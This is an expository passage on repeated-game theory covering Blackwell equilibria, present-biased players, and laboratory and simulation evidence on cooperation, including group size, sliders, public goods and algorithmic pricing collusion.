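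Cavounidis and colleagues call a single set of strategies a *Blackwell equilibrium* if it is an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. Grim trigger is one, but the proportionate strategy that Kamihigashi and Furusawa's approach gives for the running example is not, because its responses leave players exactly indifferent about cheating only at the $\delta$ for which they were computed. For $\delta = 0.8$ and $c = 1$, the prescribed response to 0.9 is 0.88. A player whose true discount factor is 0.9 would respond with 1 instead of punishing, because doing so lowers today's payoff by 0.112 and raises next period's by 0.140, which is worth 0.126 today.

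The same problem arises whenever strategies require players to randomise. Players randomise only if they are indifferent between the actions, and in a Blackwell equilibrium they must be indifferent at every sufficiently high discount factor. The difference between the actions' discounted payoffs is a power series in $\delta$, so if it is zero throughout an interval, it is zero everywhere, including at $\delta = 0$. The actions must therefore give the same current-period payoff.

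What this costs depends on what the players see:

- **Exact observation.** Punishers can no longer use every random mix, so some punishments become milder and the folk theorem's floor rises. In one example, the harshest punishment leaves a player 1/2 when $\delta$ is known, but 3/4 in a Blackwell equilibrium. In the running example and the duopoly, the harshest punishments need no randomisation, so the floor doesn't change.
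- **Noisy signals that everyone sees.** Without a shared random draw, in almost all games the players can use only non-random actions and stage-game Nash equilibria. In one prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the best equal payoff for very patient players from about 1.04 to 1. Defecting occasionally makes the signals more informative about the other player, but players are willing to do it only if future payoffs are finely tuned to $\delta$. A folk theorem still holds, under stricter conditions on the signals.
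- **Noisy signals that each player sees alone.** If the signals are independent given the actions, players in the prisoner's dilemma defect forever.

The last result is severe because very patient players in the same setting can cooperate almost fully when $\delta$ is known. With private, independent signals, a player using a non-random strategy cannot tell whether the opponent has seen good or bad news. The opponent will therefore punish after bad news but not after good news only if indifferent between punishing and not punishing, and uncertainty about $\delta$ destroys this indifference. Cooperation can still be possible in games with several stage-game equilibria. Cavounidis and colleagues give a hawk–dove game in which players cooperate in every other round at any $\delta$ above 18/23, because their play in the intervening rounds can depend on their private signals and still be a stage-game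 equilibrium on average.

### Players biased towards the present

All of this assumes that players discount at a constant rate, so they trade off two future dates the same way today as they will when the earlier date arrives. Many models of procrastination and saving drop this assumption. A present-biased player gives weight 1 to today's payoff and weights $\beta\delta, \beta\delta^2, \beta\delta^3, \dots$ to later ones, with $\beta$ below 1. Compared with a standard player, this player puts extra weight on today but trades off later periods against one another in the same way.

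Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, show that the incentive constraint keeps its form if we replace $\delta$ with an *effective discount factor*

$$\theta = \frac{\beta\delta}{1-\delta+\beta\delta}.$$

In the running example, grim trigger sustains a constant effort of up to $2\theta$, and full cooperation requires $\delta \ge 1/(1+\beta)$. This threshold is 1/2 when $\beta = 1$ and 2/3 when $\beta = 1/2$. If the present lasts as long as the observation lag $\Delta$, full cooperation requires $\rho\Delta \le \ln(1+\beta)$. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the longest lag that allows full cooperation is about 14 years when $\beta = 1$ and about 8 years when $\beta = 1/2$.

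The substitution works within one period's constraint, but the future payoffs in that constraint still depend on the ordinary $\delta$. A player may therefore plan today to deviate tomorrow and then change their mind, so checking single deviations no longer proves that longer deviations are unprofitable. Chade and colleagues show that this matters little in a repeated game. If every deviation triggers the deviator's worst continuation, a player's present and future selves agree that complying is best, and the players can sustain the same paths.

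Greater patience can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. In one of their examples, the stage game has Nash equilibria that pay player 2 either 2/11 or 1. With $\delta = 0.7$ and $\beta = 11/21$, $\theta = 0.55$. In player 2's worst equilibrium, player 2 accepts −1 for one period and then gets 1 forever, which is worth $0.45 \times (-1) + 0.55 \times 1 = 0.1$ today. By deviating, player 2 would get 0 now and 2/11 in every later period, which is also worth 0.1.

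Raising $\beta$ to 12/21 makes player 2 care more about the future and raises the effective discount factor to 4/7. Player 2 can then get $8/77 \approx 0.104$ by deviating. No equilibrium can give player 2 less than this, so the payoff of 0.1 is no longer available. In a variant of the game, the players lose an efficient payoff combination in the same way.

With ordinary discounting, this cannot happen when players can use a shared random draw, because the worst equilibrium is also the worst threat. Here it is not, because accepting −1 and then getting 1 forever is worth $0.3 \times (-1) + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.4$ when viewed one period in advance, which is better than 2/11. This punishment seems harsh on the day it starts but mild a period earlier, so the worst threat is still 2/11 forever, and greater patience makes that threat less painful.

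Chade and colleagues prove that the usual result holds again when the minmax payoffs come from a Nash equilibrium in non-random actions. The running example and the prisoner's dilemma have this property, but the duopoly does not. In every game with finitely many actions and a shared random draw, present-biased players can sustain only payoffs that ordinary players with discount factor $\theta$ could sustain.

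## What people and learning algorithms do in experiments

Many plans usually satisfy the incentive constraint, and players could sustain any of them. To learn which plans people follow, economists rely mostly on laboratory experiments, because outside the laboratory they can rarely observe how much people discount the future or what people know about each other's actions.

### Discounting in the laboratory

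Laboratory games can't go on forever, and participants who are paid the same afternoon have little reason to discount later rounds. Experimenters therefore use *random termination*, which Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, the game continues with probability $\delta$ and otherwise ends. This probability acts as the discount factor, and participants never know while playing a round that it is the last.

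The method assumes that participants understand the odds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó asked participants how long they expected games to last. Their average answer was 1.96 rounds at $\delta = 1/2$, where the correct answer is 2, and 3.81 rounds at $\delta = 3/4$, where it is 4.

It also assumes that participants care only about expected earnings and not about risk. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of these experiments, describes a test by Sherstyuk and colleagues, who paid some participants for every round and others only for the last one. Counting from 0, the game ends in round $t$ with probability $(1-\delta)\delta^t$, so the expected earnings of participants paid only for the last round equaled the discounted average of their payoffs. People who dislike risk should respond differently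 to the two schemes, but the two groups behaved similarly.

Participants may still doubt that a game could run past the laboratory's closing time, or expect a computer to crash. Their own estimate of $\delta$ would then be lower than the announced value. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore trust comparisons between different values of $\delta$ more than tests that depend on its exact value.

### How cooperation responds to δ

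Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. To compare games with different payoffs, they rescaled them so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. A lone defector then gets $1+g$, and a lone cooperator gets $-\ell$. The deviation gain is $g$ and the surplus is 1, so the critical discount factor is $g/(1+g)$.

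The table gives their estimates of how many participants cooperate in the first round of a repeated game when $g = \ell = 0.5$, which makes the critical discount factor 1/3.

| Repeated games played, including this one | $\delta = 0.105$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.895$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first game, people hardly respond to $\delta$. The earliest experiments had each participant play only one repeated game, so their results were mixed. With experience, people learn to defect when the game will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably continue.

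Cooperation also depends on whether $\delta$ exceeds the critical value. Dal Bó tested this at $\delta = 1/2$ with two similar sets of payoffs. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes when the critical value was 0.45 and in less than 3% when it was 0.54. In the pooled data, the share of participants who cooperated at the start of their seventh game was 49% when the incentive constraint allowed mutual cooperation and 14% when it didn't.

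About half of experienced participants still defect from the first round when they could sustain cooperation. Many did so even in experiments where $\delta$ was well above the critical value. In one with $\delta = 0.8$ and a critical value of 0.54, 44% cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In another with $\delta = 0.95$ and a critical value of 0.72, 60% did. Satisfying the incentive constraint is therefore close to necessary for cooperation among experienced players, but far from sufficient. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that this contradicts the common practice in economics of assuming that firms will collude as profitably as the constraint allows.

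Most participants use simple strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette list 17 treatments in which researchers either estimated strategies from choices or asked participants for them directly. In 15 of these, most participants used one of three strategies, which were always defecting, grim trigger and *tit for tat* (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action). Grim trigger and tit for tat both punish defection, but tit for tat is not subgame perfect, so its threat to punish is not credible in theory.

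### The risk of cooperating alone

The critical discount factor depends on $g$ but not on $\ell$, because it is derived by assuming that each player is certain the other will follow the plan. In a laboratory, people play with strangers who may have decided to defect from the start, so they cannot be sure which strategy the other player will choose. This *strategic uncertainty* makes $\ell$, the loss from cooperating alone, important.

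Suppose a player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, and believes that the other player uses grim trigger with probability $p$ and always defects otherwise. Grim trigger pays $1/(1-\delta)$ in total if the other player cooperates, and loses $\ell$ once if not. Always defecting earns $1+g$ once against grim trigger and nothing otherwise. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if

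$$\frac{p}{1-\delta} - (1-p)\,\ell \ge p\,(1+g).$$

If $p = 1$, this gives the critical discount factor. If the player thinks that both strategies are equally likely, then $p = 1/2$ and the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{g+\ell}{1+g+\ell}.$$

Game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* above this stricter threshold. For the prisoner's dilemma in the LSE notes, where $g$ and $\ell$ are both 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

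In the running example, a smaller effort reduces this risk. If both players intend to choose $c$, then $g$ and $\ell$ both equal $c/(2-c)$, and the stricter threshold is $2c/(2+c)$. Players with a given $\delta$ can therefore meet it with any effort up to

$$c = \frac{2\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 1/2$ this is 2/3, which still yields 89% of the first-best payoff, so players who doubt each other have a reason to aim below the $c = 1$ that the incentive constraint allows.

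Dal Bó and Fréchette find that risk dominance predicts cooperation somewhat better than the incentive constraint does. At the start of the seventh game, 56% of participants cooperate when cooperation is risk dominant and 16% when it isn't. When $\delta$ is high enough to satisfy the incentive constraint but too low for cooperation to be risk dominant, cooperation is about as rare as in games played only once. Even when cooperation is risk dominant, cooperation rates are high only in games where cooperating is worthwhile for a player who thinks the other is unlikely to cooperate.

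People also seem to update their beliefs about strangers. A participant whose last partner began by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. If the previous game lasted fifteen rounds instead of five, the likelihood of cooperating rises by six points. By contrast, the survey finds no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, altruism, gender or patience in games where the incentive constraint permits cooperation. In one experiment, most participants said their motive was to earn as much as possible in the long run.

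### When players can react within a second

Shorter reaction times reduce both the gain from cheating and the loss from cooperating alone. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested the effect of reaction time with pairs who played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's switches immediately. Another version divided the 60 seconds into eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each subperiod. In the one-shot version, they saw each other's choices only at the end of the 60 seconds.

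Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and a lone cooperator always got 0. The table shows the median share of time in which both players cooperated, after 12 periods of practice.

| Lone defector's payoff | Mutual defection payoff | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

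In later sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of subperiods from 2 to 60. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the subperiods became shorter, and with one-second subperiods it was close to its level in continuous time.

Since everyone knew when the minute would end, backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of these versions with subperiods. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by adapting Radner's 1986 argument, in which players ignore very small gains. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and then defects as fast as possible, earns at most $(T + P - 10)\,\tau$ less than one who defects at the ideal moment. Here $T$ is the lone defector's payoff, $P$ is the payoff from mutual defection and $\tau$ is the reaction time as a fraction of the period. The median reaction took 0.62 seconds, or about 1% of the period, so this maximum loss was between 0.08 and 0.16 points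 out of 10. With eight subperiods, it was between 1 and 2 points.

People responded somewhat to these gains. In about half of the cases, a player's period contained no break from mutual cooperation, and when someone ended it for good, they typically did so with less than three seconds left. Defections before the final ten seconds rarely lasted. The defector returned to cooperation first in 82% of cases, and the other player offered to resume it in another 16%. Retaliation was quick and short, much more like the punishments of one or two periods than like grim trigger.

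### Groups of two to nine

As groups grow, the incentive constraint usually changes and strategic uncertainty rises, so either could explain a fall in cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, separate the two effects experimentally. They keep the payoffs when everybody cooperates, when everybody defects, for a lone defector and for a lone cooperator the same in groups of every size. In mixed groups, a player's payoff is an average that depends on the fraction of the others who cooperate. The critical discount factor is therefore the same for two players as for nine.

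Each session had 24 participants, except for one with 22. They played 21 repeated games, seven with each of three payoff matrices. Before each game, the computer divided them into new groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected.

| Payoff matrix | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18 | 6 | 1/2 |
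| Defensive | 18 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Offensive | 22 | 6 | 2/3 |

The neutral matrix is the LSE prisoner's dilemma in different units. The defensive matrix doubles the loss from cooperating alone, and the offensive one doubles the gain from defecting alone.

Participants could change their action at any time. The game continued after each tenth of a second with probability 599/600, so it lasted a minute on average. This made $\delta$ about 0.998 per tenth of a second, far above all the critical values. In theory, every group could therefore sustain full cooperation.

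Strategic uncertainty, however, rises steeply with group size. Cooperation under grim trigger lasts only if all the others start by cooperating. If each of them does so with probability 1/2, the chance is 1/2 in a pair but 1/256 in a group of nine. For $N$ players, Martínez-Martínez and Normann derive the stricter threshold

$$\delta \ge \frac{g+\ell}{g+\ell+(1/2)^{N-2}}.$$

The table shows this threshold for the neutral matrix. The last column gives the minimum probability of each other player using grim trigger that makes it worth choosing at the experiment's $\delta$.

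| Group size | Critical discount factor | Stricter threshold | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.889 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.970 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.996 | 45% |

These probabilities assume that players react within a tenth of a second. Friedman and Oprea measured a reaction time of 0.62 seconds, which makes the relevant $\delta$ about 0.990. In a group of nine, the required probability then rises to 57%, so cooperation is no longer risk dominant.

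In the sessions with two actions, pairs cooperated 57% of the time on average and groups of nine 13%, with the other sizes in between. Full cooperation was common only in groups of two and three. Cooperation in these groups also rose with experience, by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven. Larger groups showed no such improvement. Groups of four or more lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute of a game.

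Payoffs also affected cooperation, which was on average about 9 points lower with the defensive matrix than with the neutral one. The standard incentive constraint predicts no difference between these two matrices because they have the same critical discount factor, but strategic uncertainty does predict one. The offensive matrix lowered cooperation by about 12 points.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to strategic uncertainty, since the critical discount factor did not change with size. But groups of three or more also differed from pairs in that participants could see only how many others defected, not who, and retaliation hit cooperators and defectors alike.

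### A slider in place of two buttons

In half of the sessions, participants could choose any degree of cooperation $x$ between 0 and 1 with a slider. Their payoffs were the corresponding weighted averages, as in Haag and Lagunoff's linear game. Martínez-Martínez and Normann show that grim trigger can sustain a common degree $x$ if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\ell + x\,(g-\ell)}{1+g}.$$

The threshold is 1/2 at every $x$ with the neutral matrix. With the defensive matrix it is $1 - x/2$, so partial cooperation is harder to sustain than full cooperation. With the offensive matrix it is $(1+x)/3$, so partial cooperation is easier to sustain. The slider doesn't affect full cooperation, because the most profitable deviation from $x = 1$ is still to defect completely. In theory, then, the slider can only add to the plans a group can sustain.

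Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that the slider reduced cooperation by 29 percentage points in their experiment, but this is a baseline in a regression that lets the slider's effect vary with group size, payoffs and experience. For the neutral matrix, halfway through a session and in a game of average length, the regression implies a drop of about 25 points in pairs, 17 in groups of four and almost nothing in groups of nine, which cooperated very little anyway. Cooperation declined over the 21 games, apart from brief rises in small groups near the end. Only a few pairs ever reached nearly full cooperation. The differences between the payoff matrices were no longer significant.

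Martínez-Martínez and Normann had considered whether a slider would help people build trust by starting small and raising their contributions as others matched them. This *gradualism* did not occur. According to them, too few participants were willing to make the sacrifice of moving up first so that others would follow.

The result is consistent with the theory, because a slider adds many sustainable plans and a group still has to settle on one. The slider may also make the others' behaviour harder to interpret. Participants saw only the average of the other players' positions, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann explained in their instructions that an average of 25% could mean one player at 0% and another at 50%. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation fell most in pairs, where the average is the other player's position.

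The payoffs may also have given participants little reason to start small. With the neutral matrix, the stricter threshold is the same at every $x$, so a modest plan is as risky relative to its benefits as full cooperation. With the defensive matrix, a modest plan is riskier. In the running example, by contrast, the first units of effort barely reduce a player's own payoff, and the stricter threshold falls towards zero as effort does. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would do when small contributions reduce their payoffs so little. It also compares only three sessions of each kind.

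### Contributions to a public good

Experiments on public goods usually offer graded choices. In the standard linear game, each of $n$ players decides how much of a sum of money to contribute. Every unit costs the contributor 1 and pays $m$ to each member of the group, where $m$ is below 1 but $nm$ is above 1. Withholding a unit gains $1 - m$, and the surplus per unit that everyone contributes is $nm - 1$. The critical discount factor is therefore

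$$\delta^* = \frac{1-m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

at every level of contribution. As with the neutral matrix, contributing less does not make cooperation easier to sustain.

*An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) compared games with a fixed number of rounds to games that ended at random, in groups of two and four. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's summary, contributions were no higher when the ending was random, but they fell more between the first and last rounds when participants knew the length. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Dal Bó found more cooperation with a random ending than with a fixed one of the same expected length.

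Lugovskyy and colleagues also varied the number of actions in games of fixed length. People who could only contribute everything or nothing tended to cooperate more than people with ten choices. Other evidence on this point is weaker. In a similar game, Gangadharan and Nikiforakis found in 2009 that having two actions rather than ten somewhat increased cooperation in groups of four in the early rounds, but made no difference later or in pairs. Kartal and colleagues found some gradual trust-building in a 2021 experiment in which one player decides how much to entrust to another. In some settings, though, participants trusted each other much more when the choice was all or nothing.

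### Pricing algorithms

Economists have also asked whether pricing software can learn to punish deviations and then return to cooperation. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing sellers that used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how profitable each price is after each pair of recent prices. Prices settled well above the Nash level. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut the other for a period, the rival also cut its price, and then both prices returned to their earlier level. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learner that punishes a deviation for one period, and Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, model such behaviour as one of Abreu's penal codes. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation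 with 1,024 pairs and found that the apparent punishment does not deter cheating. In 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*. Undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best deviation over many periods raised profit by 17.5% on average. The one-shot deviation principle does not rule this out, because the test tried single deviations only from the collusive prices.

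The neural networks in Frick's (2026) *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. They choose prices from a continuous range and apply what they learn about one price to similar ones. In 36% of simulations, the punishments they learn make one-period deviations unprofitable, and in the others such a deviation typically gains only hundredths of a percent. Longer deviations might still be profitable, because Frick tested only one-period deviations, which most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners also deterred. Cooperation between Q-learners depends heavily on whether they trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from separate training runs and switched off further learning, the average markup over the Nash price fell by 80%.
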